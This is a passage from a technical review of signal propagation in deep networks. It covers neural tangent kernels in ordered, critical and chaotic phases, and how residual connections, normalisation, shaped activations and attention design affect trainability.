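With 1,000 training points, these condition numbers are 501 and about 334. They grow with the size of the dataset but not with depth. The condition number of the NNGP kernel also grows with depth, because the kernel's diagonal stays at $q^*$ while its other entries approach $q^*$. This growth is at least proportional to $L$ for smooth activations and to $L^2$ for ReLU.

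At the edge of chaos, predictions still decay with depth $L$, but only as $1/L$ when the labels are balanced. Xiao and colleagues thought this slow decay explained why critical convolutional networks with thousands of layers still generalised in the 2018 experiments.

| As $L$ grows | Ordered, $\chi_1<1$ | Edge of chaos, $\chi_1=1$ | Chaotic, $\chi_1>1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal entries | Tend to $q^*/(1-\chi_1)$ | $Lq^*$ | Grow like $\chi_1^L$ |
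| Off-diagonal entries | Tend to the same value | About $Lq^*/3$ (smooth) or $Lq^*/4$ (ReLU) | Tend to $q^*c^*/(1-\mathcal C'(c^*))$ |
| $\kappa$ | Grows like $N\chi_1^{-L}/L$ | Tends to $(N+2)/2$ or $(N+3)/3$ | Tends to 1 |
| Largest stable learning rate | Constant | Falls like $1/L$ | Falls like $\chi_1^{-L}$ |
| Test prediction, balanced labels | Keeps its dependence on the input | Falls like $1/L$ | Falls like $L(\mathcal C'(c^*)/\chi_1)^L$ |

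The ratio takes many layers to get close to $1/4$. For two orthogonal inputs to a critical ReLU network, iterating the recursions gives a ratio that starts at 0, rises to 0.32 after a dozen layers, and then falls slowly, to about 0.27 at 100 layers and 0.26 at 300. Inputs that start close together take longer, because it takes more layers before their ratio behaves like that of any other pair.

Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in the companion paper *MLPs at the EOC*, made this approach precise for activation functions of the form $\phi(z)=az+b|z|$, which include ReLU. As depth increases, the inverse of the cosine distance between two inputs' activations approximates their kernel entry increasingly well. The rates above suggest why. For ReLU, $(1-c^l)^{-1/2}$ and $\Theta^l(x,x')$ both grow in proportion to $l$, so their ratio approaches a constant. They used this approximation to derive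 tight bounds on the kernel's eigenvalues. The speed at which $\kappa$ reaches its limit depends on $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 1 for the absolute value and $1/2$ for ReLU. They concluded that the absolute value is better than ReLU in this respect. This doesn't imply that the absolute value gives better predictions, because all distinct inputs look alike in the limit it reaches sooner.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

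Xiao and colleagues tested whether finite networks follow these formulas by training convolutional networks with flattening on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at 20 weight variances and 20 depths. They set each learning rate to a tenth of $2/\lambda_{\max}$, using the theoretical value of $\lambda_{\max}$. Deep in the chaotic phase, all the networks fitted their training images perfectly but classified only about 10% of test images correctly. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell as depth grew, but the networks generalised better. The depth limit for training in the ordered phase followed the depth scale $-1/\log\chi_1$, and the depth limit for generalisation in the chaotic phase followed $\xi_*$. They also tested fully connected networks trained on 16,000 images.

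The kernel theory predicts that a single chaotic network will have chance accuracy on new images. Training adds almost nothing to the network's output on a new image, so the output stays close to its value at random initialization.

They also computed the predictions of the infinitely wide networks exactly, on a grid of the same size, and found the same boundaries. In a larger sweep with 8,000 images, depths up to 100 and nine bias variances from 0.2 to 1.8, the predicted depth scales matched the results throughout.

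These results correct the 2016 hypothesis that a network can train only if information about the inputs survives to its last layer. In 2017, Philipp, Song and Carbonell had already trained tanh networks too deep for that information to survive, though the networks did not generalise. The learning rate probably explains why earlier experiments had found deep chaotic networks untrainable. Since $\lambda_{\max}$ grows like $\chi_1^L$, any fixed rate is too large beyond some depth. Xiao and colleagues instead reduced the rate to match the growth of $\lambda_{\max}$.

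A separate experiment tested the predicted limit on the learning rate, $2/\lambda_{\max}$, in fully connected networks with ten layers. This limit varies widely with the weight variance, and training failed once the learning rate exceeded about twice the limit. Since the linear model already diverges at $2/\lambda_{\max}$, the experiment supports how the limit scales with the weight variance more than its exact value. The formula still predicted the largest usable learning rate to within a factor of about two, without requiring a training run.

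### Pooling and dropout

Convolutional networks with flattening have almost the same NTK as fully connected ones at great depth, because the spatial patterns that would distinguish them die out. Global average pooling changes the picture. If an image has $D$ positions, the pooled kernel averages over $D^2$ pairs of positions, and only $D$ of these pair a position with itself. For a single image, the pooled entry is therefore

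$$\Theta_{\text{pool}}(x,x)=\Theta(x,x')+\frac1D\big(\Theta(x,x)-\Theta(x,x')\big),$$

where $\Theta(x,x')$ on the right is the common off-diagonal value. Pooling leaves the off-diagonal entries alone and shrinks the excess of the diagonal by a factor of $D$. At the edge of chaos $\kappa$ then tends to $(ND+2)/2$ for smooth activations, and in the ordered phase it is $D$ times larger than with flattening. In the chaotic phase, where the large diagonal suppresses predictions, dividing it by $D$ makes them $D$ times larger.

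Pooling should therefore help deep chaotic networks and hurt deep ordered ones. The infinite-width calculations on CIFAR-10 showed both effects, including a band of ordered networks in which flattening did much better than pooling. The usual experience that pooling improves image models comes from networks outside this band.

Dropout in the last hidden layer works in the other direction. If each neuron stays on with probability $\rho$, the off-diagonal entries do not change, while the diagonal becomes $\Theta(x,x)/\rho-(1/\rho-1)\,\sigma_b^2$. In the ordered phase the diagonal now stays above the other entries at any depth, and

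$$\kappa\to1+\frac{N\,p^*}{(1/\rho-1)(p^*-\sigma_b^2)}.$$

With a single layer of dropout, the condition number of the ordered kernel approaches a finite limit with depth instead of growing exponentially. The formula for this limit agrees with exact kernels computed for $\rho$ between 0.8 and 0.99. Dropout has the same effect as adding a constant to the diagonal in kernel regression, which makes the matrix easy to invert but removes the cancellation that let ordered networks generalise. The added constant stays fixed while the informative part of the kernel shrinks like $L\chi_1^L$, so in the limit of great depth that part no longer affects the regression, which predicts little more than the average label.

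### An uninformative limit at every initialisation

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, studied the same limit and drew a more pessimistic conclusion. Their theorems compare the kernel with its limit over all pairs of inputs whose first-layer correlation is at most $1-\epsilon$. Off the edge of chaos, there is a constant $\lambda>0$ such that

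$$\big|\Theta^L(x,x')-\lambda\big|\le e^{-\gamma L}$$

for all such pairs, where the rate $\gamma>0$ depends on $\epsilon$. For ReLU the theorem covers only the ordered phase, since the variances themselves explode in the chaotic one. On the edge, they divide the kernel by $L$. For both tanh and ReLU, $\Theta^L(x,x')/L$ then approaches its limit at the rate $\log(L)/L$, which is exact in the sense that constant multiples of it bound the largest error from above and below. The limits contain the same fractions, $1/3$ and $1/4$, that Xiao and colleagues found.

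Xiao and colleagues give the correction as $1/L$, without the logarithm. The proof by Hayou and colleagues suggests how to reconcile the two results. The logarithm's coefficient is the same for all pairs of inputs, so the term shifts all off-diagonal entries equally and cancels when the labels are balanced. Predictions depend on the differences between pairs, which are smaller by a factor of $\log L$.

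Either way, an edge-of-chaos kernel retains information about the inputs to much greater depth than other kernels. It still loses that information eventually, and Hayou and colleagues call the limit "trivial". To test whether trained networks lose it too, they compared kernel regression with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on MNIST. Kernel regression used 10,000 training images. A dash means chance accuracy, about 10%.

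| MNIST test accuracy (2019) | Kernel, edge of chaos | Kernel, ordered | Gradient descent, edge of chaos | Gradient descent, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 layers:** ReLU | 96.6% | 96.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| tanh | 95.3% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Convolutional ReLU | 97.1% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| **30 layers:** ReLU | 97.0% | – | 97.6% | – |
| tanh | 97.3% | – | 97.9% | – |
| Convolutional ReLU | 98.6% | – | 99.0% | – |
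| **300 layers:** ReLU | – | – | 98.1% | – |
| tanh | – | – | 98.5% | – |
| Convolutional ReLU | – | – | 99.4% | – |

At 300 layers, networks initialized at the edge of chaos and trained by gradient descent reached at least 98% accuracy, while every kernel failed, scoring almost 90 points lower. Hayou and colleagues concluded that the kernel regime cannot explain the performance of deep networks. The evidence is strong for networks of this depth, because no reasonable correction for training-set size would close that gap.

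The ordered column tests an extreme case, with networks far from the edge. They used $\sigma_w=0.1$ and $\sigma_b=1$, which for ReLU gives $\chi_1=0.005$ and a depth scale of a fifth of a layer. By 30 layers, the differences between kernel entries are far too small for a computer to distinguish from rounding error. In an ordered network close to the edge, these differences would have remained measurable at much greater depths. The three-layer result is more surprising, because the kernel still classified over 96% of the digits correctly even though its entries already differed by well under 1%.

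### Degenerate or well conditioned

Hayou and colleagues inferred from their theorem that the kernel matrix becomes degenerate in both the ordered and the chaotic phase, which would make training impossible. Xiao and colleagues found that the matrix becomes perfectly conditioned in the chaotic phase. Both groups calculated the off-diagonal entries correctly, but the theorem of Hayou and colleagues excludes pairs with $x=x'$, which give the diagonal entries. A matrix with constant off-diagonal entries can be anything from singular to a multiple of the identity, depending on its diagonal.

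In the ordered phase, the diagonal entries of the kernel matrix tend to the same constant as the other entries, so the matrix becomes singular. In the chaotic phase, the diagonal diverges, and training succeeds but the network fails on new inputs, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The MNIST experiments could not have shown this difference because they did not include a chaotic initialisation.

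At the edge of chaos, the limit that Hayou and colleagues derived is itself invertible, because it equals a constant off the diagonal and three or four times that constant on it. They also proved that, for inputs on a sphere and with the kernel divided by $L$, the eigenvalue of every polynomial of degree 1 or more tends to zero, so only constant functions survive. The two results are compatible because the diagonal of the kernel, which is the sum of these eigenvalues counted once per independent polynomial, does not shrink. The nonconstant part of that sum must therefore come from ever higher degrees, and the kernel turns into a constant plus a narrow spike at $x=x'$. The spike has a negligible effect on an average over the sphere, but it appears in all $N$ diagonal entries of a training matrix, where it lets the regression fit each training label without affecting the prediction anywhere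 else.

This makes the failure at 300 layers harder to explain. With 10,000 training images, the ReLU formula gives a $\kappa$ of about 3,300, which ordinary computer arithmetic handles easily, and the informative part of the kernel has shrunk only like $1/L$. The theorems assume a fixed training set as depth grows, so they do not determine whether 300 layers are enough to reduce accuracy to chance with 10,000 images. One possible cause is that the digits in MNIST are not equally common. The constant part of the kernel then favours the most frequent digit on every test image, and a classifier that always chooses that digit is right about 11% of the time.

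Holding the training set fixed also matters for the smallest eigenvalue. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* reports a 2024 result by Karhadkar and colleagues that bounds this eigenvalue away from zero at any depth, with high probability, if the training inputs are at least a minimum distance apart. As a dataset grows, its closest inputs tend to be closer together, which weakens the guarantee.

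### Classifying by a vanishing remainder

A classifier with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, uses only the sign of the prediction, so dividing every prediction by a million doesn't change the classes it assigns. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, used this fact to show that some infinitely wide and deep networks are consistent. As the number of training examples grows, the error rate of a consistent classifier approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve, whatever the distribution of the data.

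They studied networks without biases, on inputs of equal length with no negative coordinates. Scale the activation function so that pre-activations keep variance 1, and let $z$ be a standard Gaussian. Then $\chi_1=\mathbb E[\phi'(z)^2]$, and the correlation map starts at $\mathcal C(0)=\mathbb E[\phi(z)]^2$ with slope $\mathcal C'(0)=\mathbb E[\phi'(z)]^2$. The behaviour of the classifier at infinite depth depends on these two averages:

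| $\mathbb E[\phi(z)]$ | $\mathbb E[\phi'(z)]$ | Classifier at infinite depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not zero | Any | In general, majority vote: the most common training label, for every input | ReLU |
| Zero | Zero | The label of the nearest training point | $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ |
| Zero | Not zero | A vote weighted by distance | $\big(z^3+(\sqrt6-3)z\big)/\sqrt{12}$ |

The pessimistic view is correct for ReLU networks. Because the kernel's off-diagonal entries are a quarter of its diagonal entries, kernel regression predicts $\sum_iy_i/(N+3)$ for every new input. If 60 training labels are $+1$ and 40 are $-1$, this prediction is $20/103\approx0.19$, so the classifier labels every new input $+1$.

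When $\mathbb E[\phi(z)]=0$, uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated, so $c^*=0$. Any non-linear activation with this property has $\chi_1>1$ at this scaling, which makes these networks chaotic. The diagonal of the kernel explodes and the other entries tend to zero. For regression this is useless, since the prediction is zero almost everywhere. But the constant that drowned out the differences between inputs in the other cases is now zero as well. The differences are all that is left, and their relative sizes have a limit. If the slope $\mathcal C'(0)$ is not zero,

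$$\frac{\Theta^L(x,x')}{L\;\mathcal C'(0)^{L-1}}\;\to\;\frac{R(\|x-x'\|)}{\|x-x'\|^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{2\log\big(1/\mathcal C'(0)\big)}{\log\chi_1},$$

where $R$ is bounded and stays above some positive value at short distances. The denominator on the left is the same for all pairs, so it does not affect the sign. The training matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, as always in the chaotic phase, and its inverse does not affect the sign either. The classifier adds up the training labels, each weighted by the right-hand side.

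Counting layers explains the exponent of the distance. For two nearby inputs with correlation $c$, $1-c$ starts out proportional to their squared distance and grows by a factor of $\chi_1$ per layer until the inputs have separated. Each later layer multiplies their correlation by about $\mathcal C'(0)$. A closer pair separates later, so fewer layers reduce its correlation. In the consistent networks, $\chi_1=2$ and $\mathcal C'(0)=2^{-d/2}$ for data on a $d$-dimensional sphere. Halving the distance divides the initial $1-c$ by four, which delays the separation by two layers and makes the final correlation $2^d$ times larger. The weight is therefore proportional to $1/\|x-x'\|^d$, so $\alpha=d$.

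Consistency requires $\alpha=d$. The number of training points at a distance between $\delta$ and $2\delta$ from a new input is roughly proportional to $\delta^d$, so with $\alpha=d$ the points in each such range have about the same total weight. More data adds ranges closer to the input, which together gradually outweigh the distant ones. If $\alpha<d$, the distant points dominate and the classifier behaves like a majority vote. If $\alpha>d$, the nearest points dominate, and a single mislabelled neighbour can decide the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a cubic polynomial that gives $\alpha=d$ for each $d\geq 2$; the last example in the table is the one for $d=2$.

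The limiting kernel is thus trivial, but the classifier is not always. Even with a constant kernel, the constant cancels when the two classes are exactly equal in size, leaving a remainder that the classifier can use. For a critical ReLU network, the growth rates above suggest that the remainder for nearby inputs is inversely proportional to the distance between them. Close neighbours therefore get more weight, but not enough for consistency in two or more dimensions.

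Radhakrishnan and colleagues class the ordered phase as majority vote, while Xiao and colleagues found that its predictions still depend on the input. The difference may come from the order of operations. Taking the kernel to its constant limit first, then adding a little to the diagonal to make the matrix invertible, gives the average label everywhere. Inverting the matrix at each finite depth before taking the limit preserves the cancellation between small differences and large weights, so the predictions still depend on the input.

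The consistency theorem is far from a practical method. In the example for $d=2$ with 100 layers, the diagonal is about $10^{30}$ and the off-diagonal entries are around $10^{-28}$, so each training point changes the prediction by about $10^{-58}$. A computer can store such a number, but the change cannot be detected in a single trained network, because the network's random starting function is of order 1. The theorem describes the average over infinitely many networks, or a network whose starting function has been subtracted. At any finite width, random errors in the kernel entries would also have to be smaller than the entries themselves. The theorem also doesn't state how much data is enough. The balance between scales suggests that a great deal is needed, because the number of distance scales the data can resolve grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

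## Residual connections, normalisation and attention as ways to preserve signals

As depth grows, a plain network's kernel eventually becomes uninformative under every initialisation, but networks with 50 or more layers are rarely plain in practice. Most use residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers, or both. Xiao and colleagues found that networks with such components also have ordered and chaotic phases, though the phase diagram can change substantially.

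### An extra term in the recursion

In the simplest residual network, each block is one ordinary layer:

$$z_i^{l+1}(x)=z_i^l(x)+b_i^{l+1}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}^{l+1}\,\phi\big(z_j^l(x)\big).$$

The block's own output has covariance $S^{l+1}(x,x')=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]+\sigma_b^2$. In a plain network this would be all of $\Sigma^{l+1}$, but here the skip connection adds the previous layer's covariance, so $\Sigma^{l+1}=\Sigma^l+S^{l+1}$.

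The gradient with respect to the parameters of earlier layers also has two parts:

$$\nabla z_i^{l+1}=\nabla z_i^l+\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}^{l+1}\,\phi'(z_j^l)\,\nabla z_j^l.$$

In the inner product of two such gradients, the skip parts give $\Theta^l$ and the block parts give $\Theta^l\dot\Sigma^{l+1}$, as in a plain network. The cross terms contain a single random weight of size $1/\sqrt n$ and vanish as the width grows. Adding the contribution of the block's own parameters gives

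$$\Theta^{l+1}=\Theta^l\,\big(1+\dot\Sigma^{l+1}\big)+S^{l+1}.$$

The extra term is the 1 in the brackets. For ReLU without biases, each block multiplies the variance of the signal by $1+\sigma_w^2/2$, and the diagonal of the NTK grows like $L\,(1+\sigma_w^2/2)^{L-1}$. With $\sigma_w^2=2$, the variance doubles at every block, so it is about 540 million times larger after 30 layers.

This growth is the same for all inputs, so dividing by it leaves the information in the kernel intact. Correlations then follow

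$$c^{l+1}=(1-a)\,c^l+a\,\mathcal C(c^l),\qquad a=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the map of a critical plain ReLU network. The slope of the new map at $c=1$ is 1 for every $\sigma_w$. A residual ReLU network therefore behaves as if it were always at the edge of chaos, and $\sigma_w$ only sets its speed. With $\sigma_w^2=2$, $a=\tfrac12$ and correlations approach 1 about half as fast per layer as in a plain network.

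Hayou and colleagues proved that the normalised kernel's diagonal converges at the rate $1/L$ and its other entries at $\log(L)/L$, for any weight variance. In the limit, the kernel again has the same value for all pairs of distinct inputs of equal length. Repeating the edge-of-chaos calculation with the new map shows that $a$ cancels, so this value is a quarter of the diagonal, as in a plain ReLU network. Skip connections remove the need to tune $\sigma_w$, but they only slow the loss of information.

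### Scaling the blocks

Multiplying each block's output by a small number slows the loss further. Hayou and colleagues multiplied the output of block $l$ by $1/\sqrt l$. The variance then grows by a factor of $1+\sigma_w^2/(2l)$ at block $l$, so over $L$ blocks it grows only like $L^{\sigma_w^2/2}$. They give the growth of the kernel as $L^{1+\sigma_w^2/2}$, but summing the recursion gives the slower $L^{\sigma_w^2/2}\log L$, because the parameters of block $l$ also contribute with a weight of $1/l$. This slower growth fits the very slow $1/\log L$ convergence rate they found.

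For example, take two inputs that are orthogonal in the first layer and set $\sigma_w^2=2$. After 300 layers their correlation is about 0.998 without the scaling and 0.67 with it. One way to compare scalings is to count how many plain layers would change correlations by a similar amount:

| Multiplier of each block | Equivalent number of plain ReLU layers | Kernel as $L\to\infty$, after normalisation |
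|---|---|---|
| 1 | $aL$ | Same value for all distinct pairs |
| $1/\sqrt l$ | About $\tfrac12\sigma_w^2\log L$ | Same value for all distinct pairs |
| $1/\sqrt L$ | About $\tfrac12\sigma_w^2$ | Depends on the inputs |
| $1/L$ | Tends to 0 | Depends on the inputs |

Scaling each block's residual branch by $1/\sqrt L$ or $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of blocks, keeps the total effect of all the blocks bounded at any depth. The $1/\sqrt L$ scaling also affects how deep networks learn features.

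Huang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?*, studied multipliers from $1/\sqrt L$ to $1/L$. Each of their blocks has two weight matrices with a ReLU between them, and they trained only these matrices. They concluded that the kernel of a residual network, unlike that of a plain one, does not degenerate with depth. Hayou and colleagues scaled their blocks differently, so their finding that all their residual kernels become trivial does not necessarily contradict this result.

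The $1/L$ case has a simple limit. The blocks change the signal so little that the correlation $c$ between two inputs stays at its initial value throughout the network. Each block then contributes the same amount to the NTK, and for inputs of length 1 the sum is proportional to

$$\mathcal C(c)+c\,\mathcal C'(c),$$

which is the NTK of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The infinitely deep kernel is informative because it is equivalent to a shallow one. It can explain why extra residual layers do no harm, but not why they help.

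This scaling also brings finite networks closer to the theory. With a multiplier of $1/L$, the width that Huang and colleagues need for a given relative error in the kernel grows only logarithmically with depth, whereas the width in Arora and colleagues' bound for plain networks grows like $L^6$.

To find out whether scaling helps ordinary training, Hayou and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-100 with stochastic gradient descent:

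| CIFAR-100 test accuracy (about 2020) | 10 epochs, standard | 10 epochs, scaled by $1/\sqrt l$ | 160 epochs, standard | 160 epochs, scaled by $1/\sqrt l$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 54.2% | 53.9% | 72.5% | 74.1% |
| 50 layers | 51.1% | 55.4% | 73.6% | 75.0% |
| 104 layers | 47.0% | 56.4% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Scaling made the deepest network, with 104 layers, learn much faster at first, but the final advantage was only slightly larger than the reported uncertainty of about one point. Hayou and colleagues did not know whether the NTK caused the improvement. The kernel does benefit from scaling. On MNIST with 30 layers, kernel regression reached 97.0% accuracy with scaled blocks but only chance accuracy with standard ones, though both failed at 300 layers.

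### Batch normalisation removes the freeze

In *Freeze and Chaos for DNNs*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019) used "freeze" for the ordered phase, where the kernel tends to a constant. They set $\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2=1$ and scaled the activation function so that $q^*=1$. With this scaling, ReLU has $\chi_1=1-\sigma_b^2$, so any nonzero $\sigma_b$ puts it in the freeze. Even with $\sigma_b=0.1$, which gives $\chi_1=0.99$, the kernel of a six-layer network had a large constant part.

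Batch normalisation acts directly on this constant part. Suppose that it follows the last activation function and uses the whole training set as its batch. Each neuron's values then average to zero over the training set, so the average output equals the output bias. No other parameter affects this average, so the average of the kernel between any input and the training set is exactly $\sigma_b^2$. With $\sigma_b=0.1$ this is 0.01, while the entries of a very deep frozen kernel with $\chi_1=0.99$ approach 100.

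The constant direction has the largest eigenvalue in a frozen kernel, so shrinking that eigenvalue permits a higher learning rate. The network then learns a nonzero average label slowly, so the labels should have mean zero. *MimicNorm* (2020) similarly reports that batch normalisation lowers the condition number of the NTK, and describes this as one of batch normalisation's fundamental benefits.

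Jacot and colleagues obtained a similar effect by shifting and rescaling the activation function so that its output has mean 0 and variance 1 for a standard Gaussian input. They tested this on an image generator. In the freeze phase, the generator produced checkerboard patterns, which their theory predicts for this architecture. After they moved it into the chaotic phase, it produced good images without batch normalisation. They advised keeping very deep networks at the edge between the two phases, but thought that networks of moderate depth could be somewhat chaotic to train faster.

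### The cost of batch normalisation

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, showed that batch normalisation makes gradients explode in deep networks without skip connections, for almost any activation function. Changing $\sigma_w$ or $\sigma_b$ has no effect because the normalisation cancels them.

For ReLU and large batches, the rate follows from a short calculation. Subtracting the batch mean removes what the inputs have in common, so their correlation before ReLU is close to 0, and ReLU raises it to $1/\pi$. The activations have mean square $\tfrac12$, of which the next normalisation keeps $\tfrac12(1-1/\pi)$ and rescales it to 1. The mean square of the ReLU slope is $\tfrac12$, so each layer multiplies the squared gradient by

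$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\,(1-1/\pi)}=\frac{\pi}{\pi-1}\approx1.467.$$

Without biases, a ReLU shifted and rescaled as Jacot and colleagues proposed has the same $\chi_1$. Multiplying this factor over 50 layers gives about 200 million.

Yang and colleagues could not train width-384 ReLU networks deeper than about 50 layers on MNIST at any batch size. The limit was nearly the same on CIFAR-10 and with RMSProp. It was about 16 times the depth scale of the gradient explosion, which is 2.6 layers for large batches.

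Networks with 10 to 50 layers trained even though their gradients exploded at the start. The first step greatly enlarges the weights in the lower layers, where the gradients are largest. Making the input to batch normalisation ten times larger leaves the output unchanged but makes the derivative ten times smaller. The gradients therefore shrink to a similar size in every layer after one step. In deeper networks, the gradients in the lower layers shrink too much, and those layers almost stop learning.

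Making the activation function more linear raises the depth limit. Increasing the small constant that batch normalisation adds to the variance to avoid division by zero also raises it. With this constant near 1, rather than the usual $10^{-5}$ or so, gradients stopped exploding and very deep networks could train.

### Layer normalisation and skip connections together

Layer normalisation rescales the activations of one input across the neurons of a layer, instead of one neuron's activations across inputs. This gives every input's activation vector the same length. Its other effects depend on whether it is applied before or after ReLU. Before ReLU in a wide network without biases, it keeps $q=1$ and does not change correlations. The correlation map is then $\mathcal C$ for every $\sigma_w$, which puts the network at the edge of chaos. After ReLU, it also subtracts the average activation. This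 has the same effect as centring the activation function and makes the network chaotic.

Many architectures combine normalisation with skip connections by normalising only the input to each block. Each block then adds about the same variance to the signal, so the total variance grows in proportion to $l$. Block $l$ therefore contributes about $1/l$ of the total, as if its output were multiplied by $1/\sqrt l$. This gives much of the benefit of scaled blocks without an explicit multiplier.

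### Reshaping the activation function

Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, asked whether a suitable activation function could replace skip connections and normalisation layers. They considered the whole network's correlation map, $\mathcal C_f$, which in a deep network usually sends almost all correlations to nearly the same value.

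Two numbers are enough to prevent this. For inputs of equal length, $\mathcal C_f$ is a power series $\sum_kb_kc^k$ whose coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose that $\mathcal C_f(0)=b_0=0$ and that the slope at 1 is $\mathcal C_f'(1)=\sum_kk\,b_k=\zeta$. Then

$$\sum_{k\ge2}b_k\le\sum_{k\ge2}(k-1)\,b_k=\zeta-1.$$

If $\zeta=1.5$, for instance, the linear term has at least half of the weight, so the output correlation still depends clearly on the input correlation. Only a linear network has $\zeta=1$, which preserves correlations perfectly, so a nonlinear network needs $\zeta$ somewhat above 1.

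The method, Deep Kernel Shaping, has four main steps:

1. Derive the length and correlation maps of the network and its parts from the architecture.
2. Impose four conditions. Inputs of unit mean square keep their length, the length map has slope 1 there, orthogonal inputs stay orthogonal, and the slope of the correlation map at 1 stays within $\zeta$.
3. Convert the limit on the whole network's slope into a slope for each layer. In a plain network the slopes multiply, so each layer needs $\chi_1=\zeta^{1/L}$, which is about 1.004 for 100 layers and $\zeta=1.5$.
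4. Replace $\phi(z)$ by $k_1\phi(k_2z+k_3)+k_4$ and solve for the four constants.

The networks are therefore slightly chaotic, but less so as depth grows. The constants do not change which functions the network can represent, because its weights and biases could absorb them. Martens and colleagues initialised convolutional filters to be zero everywhere except at the centre, as in the 10,000-layer networks of 2018.

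They tested the method on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With stochastic gradient descent, residual networks without normalisation trained about as fast as standard residual networks. Networks without skip connections matched this speed only with K-FAC, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss and takes larger steps in flat directions, or a similar optimiser called Shampoo. K-FAC was not enough without the method, even with earlier initialisation methods. With or without skip connections, test accuracy was slightly below that of standard residual networks. The method also worked with activation functions that usually perform badly, such as the logistic sigmoid. A well-shaped kernel at initialisation thus made deep plain networks trainable.

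Deep Kernel Shaping does not fit ReLU well, because shifting ReLU moves its kink away from zero. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, instead used leaky ReLU, which has a slope $k$ between 0 and 1 for negative inputs. Once it is scaled to preserve variance, its correlation map is

$$(1-w)\,c+w\,\mathcal C(c),\qquad w=\frac{(1-k)^2}{1+k^2}.$$

This is the map of a residual ReLU network, with $w$ in place of $a$. Leaking some of the negative signal therefore has the same effect on correlations at initialisation as a skip connection. The Tailored Activation Transformations method sets $k$ so that orthogonal inputs leave the whole network with a chosen correlation below 1. $k$ has to be about 0.57 for a correlation of 0.9 after 100 layers. On ImageNet, the resulting plain networks were competitive in accuracy with residual networks of the same size, and did not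 get worse with depth.

### Why attention makes tokens alike

A transformer takes a sequence of $T$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of $n$ numbers. Its attention layers let tokens exchange information. Token $t$ assigns every token $s$ a score and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ts}=\frac{(W_Qx_t)\cdot(W_Kx_s)}{\sqrt n},\qquad A_{ts}=\frac{e^{a_{ts}}}{\sum_{r}e^{a_{tr}}}.$$

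The new representation of token $t$ is the weighted average $\sum_sA_{ts}W_Vx_s$. The query, key and value weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are random at initialisation. The relevant correlation here is between two tokens in the same sequence rather than between two inputs.

If all the scores are close to zero, every token receives the same average of the sequence, and all tokens become identical after one layer, which is called rank collapse. Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that networks made only of attention layers collapse doubly exponentially fast with depth. Noci and colleagues showed in 2022 that the query and key gradients then vanish, because when all tokens are the same, it makes no difference which of them a token attends to.

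Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated what happens for any size of query and key weights when sequences are very long. Let all tokens have mean square 1 and correlation $c$ with each other, and let $Y=\sum_sA_{ts}^2$. This is $1/T$ if token $t$ attends equally to all tokens and 1 if it attends to only one. Attention then changes the correlation to

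$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)\,Y}.$$

$Y$ tends to zero when the standard deviation of the scores is below $\sqrt{2\log T/(1-c)}$. For 1,024 uncorrelated tokens, this threshold is about 3.7. Query and key weights of variance $1/n$ give a standard deviation of 1, so ordinary initialisations are well inside the region of rank collapse.

Raising the scores above the threshold keeps tokens distinct but causes entropy collapse, in which each token attends to only a few others, selected by the random weights. Training then becomes unstable, and skip connections do not help. In real sequences the change is gradual and begins at about half the threshold. Giorlandino and Goldt concluded that only small query and key weights combined with a strong skip connection would work.

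### How strong the skip connection must be

Let the skip connection multiply its input by $\alpha$ before adding the attention output, and let the value weights preserve variance. With uniform attention, the output has covariance $c$ both for a token with itself and for two different tokens. Adding the skip connection gives a variance of $c+\alpha^2$ and a covariance of $c+\alpha^2c$. The ratio of these is the new correlation, which satisfies

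$$\frac{c^{l+1}}{1-c^{l+1}}=\Big(1+\frac1{\alpha^2}\Big)\,\frac{c^l}{1-c^l}.$$

If $\alpha=1$, the ratio $c/(1-c)$ doubles in every layer, so a correlation of 0.01 between tokens grows to 0.91 after ten layers. If $\alpha^2=60$, it grows to only 0.027 after 60 layers. Keeping the correlation small therefore requires $\alpha^2$ to grow roughly in proportion to the depth $L$, which is equivalent to scaling the residual blocks by $1/\sqrt L$.

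This calculation assumes Post-Norm, the original transformer's design, in which layer normalisation follows each addition and resets the variance to 1. In the Pre-Norm design, normalisation acts only on the input to each block, so the variance on the skip path grows and later blocks contribute a smaller share of the signal. The factor $1+1/\alpha^2$ becomes roughly $1+1/l$ at layer $l$, and the product over the layers grows polynomially instead of exponentially. The full calculations by Giorlandino and Goldt, which also include the small fully connected network after each attention layer, confirm that collapse happens at much greater depth with Pre-Norm.

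Changing attention itself can also preserve signals. Giorlandino and Goldt subtracted the average value vector of the sequence from the attention output. At initialisation that average is nearly all that attention produces, so the block initially adds almost nothing to the tokens carried by the skip connection. In preliminary experiments, 30-layer transformers with this change trained at settings where standard attention failed. Others have modified attention so that each token initially attends mainly to itself.

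### Does the initialisation predict training?

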